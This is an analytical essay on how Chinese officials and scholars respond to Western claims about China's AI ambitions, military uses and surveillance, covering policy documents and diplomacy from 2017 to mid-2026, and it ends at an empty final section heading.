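# How Chinese Officials and Scholars Answer Western Claims About China's AI Aims

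## Western claims about China's AI aims, and the charge of a Cold War mentality

Since about 2017, governments, companies and analysts in the United States and Europe have made various claims about China's aims for artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest are that Beijing intends to lead the world in the technology, that it would use a lead for military power, and that it would help other governments watch and censor their citizens. Newer claims are that China copies American models and uses cooperation to gain influence. Chinese officials and scholars reject most of these claims and often accuse the critics of a "Cold War mentality". Since October 2023, when Beijing issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, they have also been able to cite official proposals.

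### The 2017 plan and its goal for 2030

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy, the goal for 2030 is that "China's AI theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels", making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center". The plan also called for the core AI industry's output to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

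Scholars have disagreed over how to translate the phrase about the innovation centre. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), researchers in Britain and China, argued that the original refers only to "a primary AI innovation center of the world". In their view, the stronger English version led Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, to announce that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The Chinese phrase, as the state news agency Xinhua printed it in an interview with a vice minister, is 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean "main", "major" or "primary", so the phrase alone does not show whether the planners meant one centre or several. English versions from Chinese state sources also differ. The State Council's summary,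 *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has "a global innovation center", while Wang (2017), in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN, used "the world's premier".

The article probably matters less than this dispute suggests, because other passages leave little doubt about the ambition. The planners want China to build a "first-mover advantage" and, by 2030, to be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". It is fair to describe that as seeking world leadership. "Dominance" is less accurate if it means holding others down, because the plan contains no commitment to obstruct another country's AI and names no country to overtake. The planners also admit that China trails the developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips and top talent.

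The goal is a loose commitment because the State Council set no measure for being a primary innovation centre, whereas anyone can check whether an industry has passed 1 trillion yuan. The plan mainly binds the Chinese bureaucracy, since it gives the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to carry it out and calls for schedules and yearly assessments. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a commentary by the plan's translators, describes the plan as full of vague and grandiose language but still containing real signals. Chinese officials saw early how the goal might sound abroad. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), published two days after the plan, vice minister Li Meng denied that China aimed to challenge the status of other countries. His denial concerned China's intent and did not address what would happen to the present leader if China succeeded.

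The American claim took its best-known official form in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members chaired by Schmidt. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans should take seriously China's "ambition to surpass the United States" in AI, which they expected it to pursue over the next ten years. They called China a peer in many areas of AI and asked for 40 billion dollars in federal research money. Where the State Council had set a level for China to reach, the commissioners described a rival about to overtake the United States in a competition that they said America must win. This is the idea of an AI race between two countries, which one of them will win.

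### Military power and surveillance

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were investing in AI to gain military strength relative to other countries, "with an eye toward reshaping the balance of power". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, quotes him as an example of the view that states are racing to militarise AI. The 2017 plan supports part of this view, since it shows directly that China wants AI for its armed forces. A section on "military-civilian integration" calls for AI in command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment, and even the State Council's short English summary lists military uses. The plan does not show how China would use a military lead. China is also not alone in wanting one, since the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy, as He and Heeks note, seeks "decisive superiority on the battlefield".

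China gave a formal answer on 13 December 2021, when it submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference in Geneva of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to Xinhua (2021). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) asks countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use military AI "to start a war or pursue hegemony". It calls for human control of weapon systems and for efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also accepts that countries will go on "developing advanced weapon systems".

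The headline of The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) is correct. The ministry's paper doesn't define human control, provide any means of inspection, or bind China to anything. But the article is too harsh in dismissing the paper as gibberish, since the demand that humans be able to stop a weapon is concrete enough for others to hold against China later.

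Schmidt and Work wrote that China employs AI as "a tool of repression and surveillance" at home and, increasingly, abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had already argued in 2018 that Beijing was spreading its methods of internet censorship and control through training sessions for foreign officials. The 2017 plan is good evidence for the claim about China's use of AI at home. It calls for video analysis and biometric identification in policing, and for systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to maintain social stability.

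The claim about surveillance abroad needs separate evidence. China's planners do want Chinese AI widely used along the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and investment, but they do not mention surveillance there, and Schmidt and Work's letter gives no example of it. In late 2021 China signed non-binding UNESCO guidelines against social scoring and mass surveillance, but this is weak evidence against the claim. CNA, an American research organisation, did not expect China to abolish its own surveillance programme as a result (*The China AI and Autonomy Report*, 2021).

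### What "Cold War mentality" means, and who uses the phrase

The phrase "Cold War mentality" (冷战思维) combines several accusations. One is that the critic sorts the world into rival blocs and expects every other country to join one. Another is that the critic treats any Chinese gain as somebody else's loss, which is what Chinese officials mean by "zero-sum" thinking. A third is that the critic judges a policy by the political system behind it, and so sees a research subsidy as ordinary in Japan but sinister in China.

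Chinese spokespeople used the phrase "Cold War mentality" long before they had to defend an AI policy. In December 2017 the Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China a strategic competitor in trade as well as in arms. The next day the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying urged Washington to give up its Cold War mentality. In February 2018 China's defence ministry answered the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy in much the same terms. He and Heeks record that Beijing has since used the phrase against American measures to curb Chinese firms' access to technology, supply chains and investment. The 2021 position paper makes the same point more diplomatically, opposing "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security".

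Chinese statements are evidence of different things depending on who makes them. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson can be relied on for the government's position on a given day, but not for what happened inside a company or a military laboratory. The Commerce Ministry administers China's own trade restrictions, so its statements sometimes announce measures that outsiders can check. Embassies mostly repeat Beijing's position to the host country's press, often in reply to a reporter's question. State media show what the authorities are content for people to read, but their wording is not always careful, as the competing translations of the 2030 goal show.

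Scholars' independence is harder to judge. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, both belong to a national expert committee on AI governance. They argue under their own names and know policymaking firsthand, but they work within a system that can punish dissent. When such a scholar concedes a point to a Western critic, it is therefore more informative than agreement with the ministry, which is weak evidence that the ministry is right.

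### Does the charge answer the claims?

The charge of a Cold War mentality does not refute the claim that China wants to lead in AI, or the claim that it intends to put AI to military use. Both claims rest on a Chinese government plan, and the mentality of the people who repeat them does not affect whether they are true. To refute either claim, an official would have to show that the plan says something else or that China has since dropped it.

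The charge of a Cold War mentality is stronger against arguments that infer China's aims directly from the nature of its government. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give a crude example from 2019, when Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the US State Department, described the contest with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". She added that China was the first "great power competitor that is not Caucasian", which supports no conclusion about AI policy.

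Schmidt and Work begin their argument for a "values competition" with how China uses AI at home, which is legitimate evidence. Their step from domestic repression to a programme of exporting it is weaker, because readers are likely to accept it only if they already think the type of regime settles the question. A rough test is whether the conclusion would still hold if a democracy had published the same plan. The conclusion that China wants to lead would hold, but the claim that it will use its lead to subdue others needs more evidence.

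The same charge can be made against China. In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said China should "firmly seize the strategic initiative". Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a Western criticism of Cold War analogies, blames public statements and national plans from both governments for the zero-sum dynamic.

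He and Heeks base this kind of criticism on a wider set of sources. They searched two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war", removed works on business management or other rivalries, and kept 62 publications that had appeared by 2024. They also added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, which they selected by hand because there were too many for a systematic search. Their review maps the arguments but cannot show how many experts hold each view, because a search for a loaded phrase tends to find people who feel strongly about it.

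They trace the term to an article in *Wired* magazine in October 2018. Writers who accept it reason that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles, and that states and defence contractors are already investing heavily. Some also point to an ideological contest between democracies and autocracies. He and Heeks use "securitisation" for the general process in which officials present a subject as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures.

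The objections He and Heeks collect vary in strength. One is that Western writers exaggerate Chinese capabilities. Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, accept that some security concerns are genuine but find little evidence of a contest between only two powers. He and Heeks cite Bryson and Malikova's figures, in which American firms had more than six times the market value of Chinese ones in 2020, and a later count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese. This objection has weakened since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed on a par with some leading American systems. He and Heeks note that the release reopened the question.

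Another objection is that talk of a Chinese threat helps American technology companies resist regulation and win public money, and He and Heeks report criticism of Schmidt for warning about China while seeking investment opportunities in its AI industry. This may well be true, but a self-interested warning can still be correct, so the objection has the same flaw as the Cold War charge.

The objection about consequences is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He and Heeks describe a loop in which each side's talk of threat justifies the other's. They cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Meanwhile, researchers lose collaborators, Chinese-American scientists come under suspicion, and third countries feel pressure to choose a side. He and Heeks suspect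 that Beijing's own complaints about a "cold war mentality" have helped make the Cold War story popular.

### The case for misunderstanding

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi and three co-authors offer a gentler explanation of the mistrust than either government does. They accept that real disagreements exist, but think misunderstandings undermine trust more than people usually suppose. Their paper draws on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, where some participants knew of Western meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese attendees.

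They name several Western misunderstandings about China. China's social credit system is a patchwork of separate schemes, and financial institutions issue most of the scores, but many people believe it gives each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens a single score. Western ideas about Chinese indifference to privacy may be out of date, since the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for breaching data rules. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may be wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers tend to equate "the West" with the United States and overlook how much Europe differs from it, especially on privacy law. Language makes it harder for Western researchers to understand China than the reverse, since Chinese researchers usually read English and few Western ones read Chinese.

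The authors propose modest, academic remedies: joint research projects, several good translations of each important document, conferences that move between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers. They also argue that countries can agree on a practical rule while justifying it differently, as Buddhist and Western thinkers have done with human rights. They consider a philosopher's objection that such agreements may be too thin to mean anything, and reply that a norm supported by several traditions should be sturdier than one that rests on a single tradition.

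This explains some of the mistrust, but not the hardest parts. Better translation would not change the 2017 plan's section on military-civilian integration, and the paper itself lists the mixing of civil and military sectors among the deep disagreements that will remain. It leaves the power relations between states largely to later research. The paper also did little to change the debate. Gabbott looked back on it about two and a half years later in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* and found that few people outside a small academic circle had noticed it.

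## China's official proposals, 2023 to 2025

Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the paper on misunderstandings, briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023 at its first debate on AI. At the same meeting, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, offered a general set of principles. Until then, Chinese diplomats had mostly rejected foreign criticism or issued papers on single subjects, such as military AI in 2021 and AI ethics in 2022. Over the next two years, China followed Zhang's principles with a governance initiative, a UN resolution, a 13-point plan and a proposal for a new international organisation.

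### The Security Council, July 2023

The verbatim record of the meeting, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), records Zhang's five principles. He wanted governments to put ethics first, keep AI safe and controllable, give developing countries fair access, keep science open across borders, and use AI peacefully. He said humans should always be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own "national conditions", wording that excludes China's domestic rules from the discussion.

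Zhang made his complaint about the West under the heading of fairness. In the UN record, he accuses "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony. Another English version, AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has the singular "a certain developed country". Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, also used the singular, and in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* took the remark as a thinly veiled attack on US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Zhang's accusation was much the same as the charge of "Cold War mentality", though he didn't use that phrase.

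Zeng Yi said that he was giving a personal view, and he went much further than Zhang on risk. He told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry "a risk of causing human extinction". He said that people have not yet found a way to protect themselves if AI exploits human weaknesses, and that such an AI would not even know what death means. In the longer term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security. Zhang thanked him but did not mention extinction or back the working group, and suggested only that the Council study AI in conflicts. Zeng's speech shows that a Chinese scientist could give this warning in front of his own ambassador, but it does not show that Beijing shared his view.

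Several other speakers had domestic repression in mind, though they did not name China. The American delegate said that no state should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Japan's minister said that AI should not be "a tool for rulers". Zhang spoke after the Japanese minister and did not respond to this. His argument was about equality between countries.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

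Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) then asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Huang found the timing striking because Britain was to host its AI Safety Summit two weeks later and the G7, a group of rich democracies, was resuming its own talks on AI. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of 11 suggestions and names no country, but several of the suggestions are clearly responses to specific Western policies.

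Under the Initiative, every country would have the same right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system". The phrase "social system" is a response to Schmidt and Work's 2021 argument that AI is a contest of values between democracies and authoritarian states. By this reasoning, a country's political system would not justify denying it chips.

These rights belong to countries, however, and a government could have all of them while using AI to watch its own citizens. The Initiative does oppose the illegal collection of personal data and discrimination by ethnicity or belief, and it lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. But it has no clause on state surveillance or free expression and does not use the term "human rights", although Huang notes that China had discussed human rights and basic freedoms in its 2022 paper on ethics.

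China came closest to replying in February 2025, after US Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens. According to the state-run Global Times, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China takes AI safety seriously, supports innovation by its companies and helps developing countries, none of which addresses the control of citizens.

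Under the sovereignty clause, AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and AI should not be used to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The clause would be a weak answer to the claim that China exports surveillance, because a company can sell a surveillance system to a government whose laws allow it and still comply fully. Huang also saw a defensive purpose, since the worry about manipulated opinion resembles what Chinese policymakers said after ChatGPT's release.

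China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, an objection aimed at American efforts to organise technology policy among like-minded states. The objection applies less well to the G7, whose talks on generative AI did not stop anyone's research. Xi had himself proposed an AI study group for BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, in August 2023. Although BRICS is also a club, his proposal is consistent with the clause, which condemns only clubs that exist to hold others back.

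The next sentence of the Initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is clearly aimed at the US export controls. Huang concluded that Beijing was using the Initiative to protect its sovereignty and its own access to AI while it was falling behind on the most advanced systems. He is right that China is acting in its own interest, but poorer countries may want the same access, and he accepted that China's case on their behalf was powerful. Chinese officials do not really deny the self-interest. They reply that China is itself a developing country and is defending a right it shares with the others.

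China mostly agreed with Western governments on testing. The Initiative proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems, and Huang found this consistent with American, British and European proposals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had already told the Security Council that China's new rules for generative AI relied on some form of testing, as Western frameworks did. The proposal supported China's case for joining the safety talks that Britain was about to host. The clause does not specify who would do the testing or what result would keep a system off the market.

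The proposal has one sentence on military AI, in which China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. That is less than China asked of states in its 2021 position paper, and it does little to answer the claim that China wants AI for military power.

Finally, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This answers the Western preference for smaller forums. The idea had support outside China, as the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had welcomed calls for such a body in July. China's position was also cautious, because it promised to support discussions and not any particular institution.

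In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix 2025), Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, attributes China's preference for the UN to its power there. He says that as a permanent member of the Security Council, China effectively has a veto over anything the UN does. This is true of the Council but not of the whole UN, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

### The 2024 resolution on capacity building

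China took its next proposal to the General Assembly, which in July 2024 adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity building, meaning help for poorer countries to gain the skills, computing power and models they need to use AI. Wang and Zhang (2025) wrote in *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules*, a Global Times article, that over 140 countries supported it. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025), Guo said that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus. These accounts can both be true, because consensus means that the Assembly held no vote. The 140 must therefore be countries that declared their support, and no member, including the United States, insisted on voting against it.

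The resolution on capacity building is the best evidence from the period that China's programme appeals well beyond its close partners. However, governments can support capacity building without giving anything up or offending anyone. Wang and Zhang cited the resolution as a sign of "global consensus on AI governance", but a government can want training and computing power from China without accepting its view of export controls or sovereignty. China also set up a "group of friends" at the UN to promote capacity building and issued its own action plan on the subject.

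### The answer to the chip rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on exports of AI chips. CISS's *海外信息专报* (2025), a Tsinghua University digest of foreign analysis, summarises an account of the rule by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips almost without limit, most other countries faced quotas, and adversaries such as China could buy almost none. Winter-Levy thought Washington wanted to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and to win over "swing" countries that also worked with China, such as the United Arab Emirates.

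Guo answered the next day, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China". He said AI was humanity's common asset and should not become "a game for the rich countries and ...". He also accused Washington of splitting the world into tiers to preserve its supremacy, and said its real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make progress. The Commerce Ministry argued that the rule would disrupt normal trade and hurt companies everywhere, including American ones.

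The Global Times put "new tech Cold War" in quotation marks under its headline. In the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guo said that the American approach had "triggered concerns from various quarters about a new tech Cold War", without saying whose concerns they were. The newspaper kept the word "concern" and so did not misquote him, but it gave prominence to words he had attributed to others. China Daily, another state newspaper, translated the phrase as "new technology Cold War" and also attributed the concern to others.

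Guo described the tiers accurately, and the quotas did apply to many developing countries. His claim about their purpose is harder to support. If Winter-Levy was right, the Americans wanted to draw middle-tier countries closer to them. That would be a reason to ration chips to those countries, but not to keep them poor. Guo also promised "firm measures" to protect Chinese companies but did not say what they would be.

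At least one Chinese scholar used the language of competition. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Wang and Zhang that it was only a matter of time before China caught up "or even takes the lead", possibly by changing lanes in the race. His remarks are close to the American picture of an AI race and appeared in the same article as the ministry's complaint.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

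Beijing published its most detailed programme on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the 13 points ask governments, companies and others to:

1. use AI for economic growth and the UN's development goals;
2. cooperate on innovation and remove technology barriers;
3. apply AI in industry, health care, education, farming and other fields;
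4. build clean power, networks and data centres, with support for the Global South;
5. create open-source communities across borders;
6. improve the supply of data and let it flow lawfully between countries;
7. set standards for AI's use of energy and water;
8. agree on technical standards through existing international bodies;
9. have the public sector take the lead in using AI, with regular safety assessments;
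10. assess risks, test systems and share information about threats;
11. carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, and support a new UN scientific panel and a new UN dialogue on AI;
12. help developing countries with laboratories, training and data;
13. give companies, researchers and think tanks a part in governance.

The last point is a small departure. Webster observed that China had traditionally wanted governments alone to run the internet, whereas this "multi-stakeholder" model includes other parties. Otherwise he found the rhetoric familiar and the language "pretty fluffy". He said that the plan does not commit China to anything specific and that no other government or organisation signed it. The Chinese commentator Liu Dian, however, called the plan "jointly initiated by China and global partners" in *A new paradigm* (2025). The ministry's text supports Webster, since it lists no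 signatories and states only that the conference published it.

Webster was also puzzled that China favours open source while insisting that AI remain controllable. Censorship within China makes these positions harder to reconcile. Chinese regulators require chatbots to avoid politically sensitive subjects, and the DeepSeek app does so. In 2023, ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Huang's article, called the Initiative's support for open source "particularly awkward" because China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

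The Action Plan does not address this objection. It limits the free exchange of technology to "non-sensitive" resources without defining the term, so each government can presumably decide what is sensitive. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and Webster mentioned that the American company Perplexity had tried to remove the censorship from them. A defender of China could therefore say that openness abroad is real even if information at home is not free, but this openness benefits foreign developers and does not help Chinese users of the app.

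### Li Qiang's speech and the American plan

Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference on the day the Action Plan appeared. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he said AI must remain a tool under human control and called for global rules with broad support. Without naming a country, he warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, as translated in The Star's *China warns of AI ‘monopoly’ as US effort quickens* (2025). He also said that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck, so China had a direct interest in opposing such restrictions.

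His main proposal was a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu discussed it at a roundtable with representatives of more than 30 countries, as w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* reported. Germany and South Korea attended, so Beijing was approaching countries beyond its close partners, but attending did not commit them to join. The proposal led to the founding of WAICO in July 2026.

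Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had released its own plan, "Winning the Race". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces most of it. The administration wanted to export American hardware, models and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", to keep them from depending on rivals. It wanted tighter enforcement of chip controls, including checks on chips' locations. It also wanted American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, where it said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Government testers were to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

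China's Action Plan contains nothing comparable about the United States. Li's criticism was indirect, and his offer was open in principle to every country. The contrast helped Beijing diplomatically, because it could present itself as the cooperative power without having to prove that the Americans saw AI as a race. Webster thought the timing was probably a coincidence, although he wondered whether China had chosen the name "action plan" because it knew an American one was coming.

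The two plans also have more in common than their tone suggests. Both governments encourage open models and the use of AI in industry, and both want other countries to adopt their technology. The United States demands that AI companies selling to the government keep their models "objective" and free of ideological bias. Webster saw a resemblance to Chinese regulation, since officials would presumably decide what counts as objective.

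The comparison somewhat favors China because the documents have different readers. The American plan gives instructions to federal agencies and usually names the agency responsible. China's Action Plan is an appeal to foreign governments, so one would expect it to contain little about outcompeting them. The closer Chinese equivalent to the American plan is the State Council's 2017 development plan, which uses far more competitive language than the Action Plan.

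## Scholars dispute the race story and a new organisation is founded, April to July 2026

On the evening of 29 April 2026, a Chinese scholar told a meeting at the US Capitol that the United States and China were not in an AI race. The Trump administration had titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Senator Bernie Sanders had called the meeting to discuss whether AI could escape human control and how countries might prevent it. His guests were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Chinese accounts often give the date as 30 April because it was seven in the morning in Beijing.

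Both Chinese guests have advised their government. Xue is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) in Pekingnology, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debates. In *Agile Governance*, the podcast host Kaiser Kuo calls him an intellectual architect of China's agile governance policy, under which regulators write rules quickly and correct them later. Zeng, who warned the Security Council in 2023 about human extinction, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has worked with Xue on the expert committee.

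### What Xue and Zeng argued

Xue thought that governments had tried to deal with AI risks together, but "not enough and not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology, and rivalry between the major AI countries. His own institute published his answers in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), where his argument about the race has four steps:

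1. The story that the United States and China are in an AI race is an "inaccurate narrative".
2. Many leading AI companies are American or Chinese today, but a disruptive innovation could bring companies from other countries to the front.
3. The real contest is therefore among companies worldwide, over who can offer better models and services at the least risk to society.
4. Safety is a shared interest, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The two countries can work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

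The second step is the weakest. New leaders may well appear one day, but that wouldn't make the usual description of 2026 false. The third step leaves out governments, even though Washington restricts the sale of chips and Beijing has set national goals for AI since 2017. The fourth step is much stronger and doesn't depend on the others, because two countries can be racing and still both suffer from the same accident.

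Zeng spoke mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. In Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said that nobody has scientific evidence that such a system can be kept safe, or a practical way to do it. He mentioned a statement on stopping superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported. He also thought people misjudge present-day AI, which processes information without understanding what it is doing, and that this mistake could itself lead to catastrophe.

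Zeng said that AI mirrors human conduct. His institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a human counterpart for each. But he was more hopeful than Krueger and believed that people might one day build a "super altruistic" AI if they also learned to treat other species better. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI completely safe, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. That inference is loose because their results rule out a general method for settling every case, not a proof about one particular system. His practical conclusion, that developers should make AI as safe as they can before going further, holds either way.

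Zeng also asked scientists to keep "a very independent role" and to speak from science rather than "from the perspective of benefit". He wanted governments to move from agreement to measures that engineers could carry out.

### The critics and the scholars' state ties

Before the meeting began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". The headline of a Washington Post editorial called the senator's hopes of working with China a dangerous fantasy. According to Pekingnology, the editorial noted that the two Chinese academics had argued for using the United Nations to create guardrails.

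Sanders answered two critics, Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, on the day of the meeting. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he said that if Trump can sit down with Xi, American scientists can sit down with Chinese ones. He added that competition does not rule out cooperation on safety.

Bessent's objection is about who should write the rules and does not address whether superintelligence is dangerous. It is also close to what Chinese officials mean by zero-sum thinking, since he treated any standard from outside the United States as a threat in itself. Sanders's reply shows that the meeting was not improper. It does not settle how far to trust the guests, because everyone at a summit knows that the other side is bargaining for its own country, whereas Sanders introduced Xue and Zeng as experts.

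Fox News described the two as "Chinese AI governance officials", a phrase Pekingnology also quotes. That is wrong about their main jobs, but Xue chairs a national expert committee and is hardly an outsider. His position matters most when he describes things his listeners cannot easily check. He told Sanders that China's rules had supported AI development "in a balanced way" and that new regulations were meant to keep online information accurate. He did not mention the requirement that Chinese chatbots avoid politically sensitive subjects. He conceded that the system has "weaknesses and problems" but did not say what they were.

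The scholars' arguments are less vulnerable, because a listener can judge them without relying on the speaker. Krueger, who holds no Chinese post, was at least as alarmed as Zeng and thought companies could build superintelligence within five years. Stopping its development would also restrict Chinese companies. A sceptic could reply that a pause helps whichever country is behind. This is a serious objection to any pause without a way to check that both sides have stopped, and it would be just as serious if an American had proposed the pause. Zeng's demand for independence is hard for a state adviser to meet, as it is for a scientist on an AI company's payroll.

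### Learning from the Cold War, or avoiding it

Two weeks later, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argued for cooperation. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao calls China and the United States "the world's two leading AI powers" and accepts that neither wants to fall behind. This is closer to the American view than Xue's account of a global contest among companies. Xiao objects to treating rivalry as the only way to see AI, because that makes safety talks politically difficult when they are most needed.

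The essay concentrates on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its best argument is that in a crisis, a government might not be able to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. Xiao reports that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have continued despite the tension, and recommends a channel for reporting major AI incidents. The essay asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" but makes no similar request of Beijing.

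Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* goes further and uses the Cold War as a partial model. Even at the height of their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines, signed arms control agreements and found other ways to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Xiao thinks China and the United States could start with narrower steps, such as a shared vocabulary for risks and exercises that simulate AI failures. Unlike the May essay, this one attributes the language of a race to both countries. Xiao says such language rewards speed over safety and makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile.

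Zheng Yongnian, a well-known Chinese political scientist, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson after the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in 2024. In Geopolitechs' *Hoping that the Sino-U.S. Dialogue on AI*, he recalled Henry Kissinger's comparison of AI talks to nuclear negotiations and hoped they would not follow that pattern. He considered the US–Soviet talks a cautious "cold peace" between countries that could destroy each other. He argued that AI is different because people use it every day and it spreads easily, while nuclear weapons are remote from daily life. He wanted the two countries to learn from each other, with China supplying the regulatory "brakes" and the United States the "engine".

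Chinese scholars thus reject one comparison with the Cold War, and some adopt another. The two positions are consistent, because a government can want a hotline with a rival without seeing the rival's every gain as its own loss. But hotlines and arms control are tools for rivals who expect to remain rivals, so Xiao's model is closer to the American view than the official complaint about a "Cold War mentality" is. Zheng, despite his hopes, also spoke in terms of rivalry, saying in the same interview that China had "a significant chance to surpass the U.S." and that Europe had fallen behind in "the AI race".

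On 5 June, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). She cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, the World AI Conference and the planned organisation in Shanghai as proof of China's openness. Xue had claimed that the race story was inaccurate, but Mao said only how things should be, which could be true even if a race were already under way. The economist Liu Gang made a more factual claim, telling the newspaper that Chinese and American companies still cooperate on model development, robotics and open-source software, but the article gives no example of a joint project.

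### The founding of WAICO

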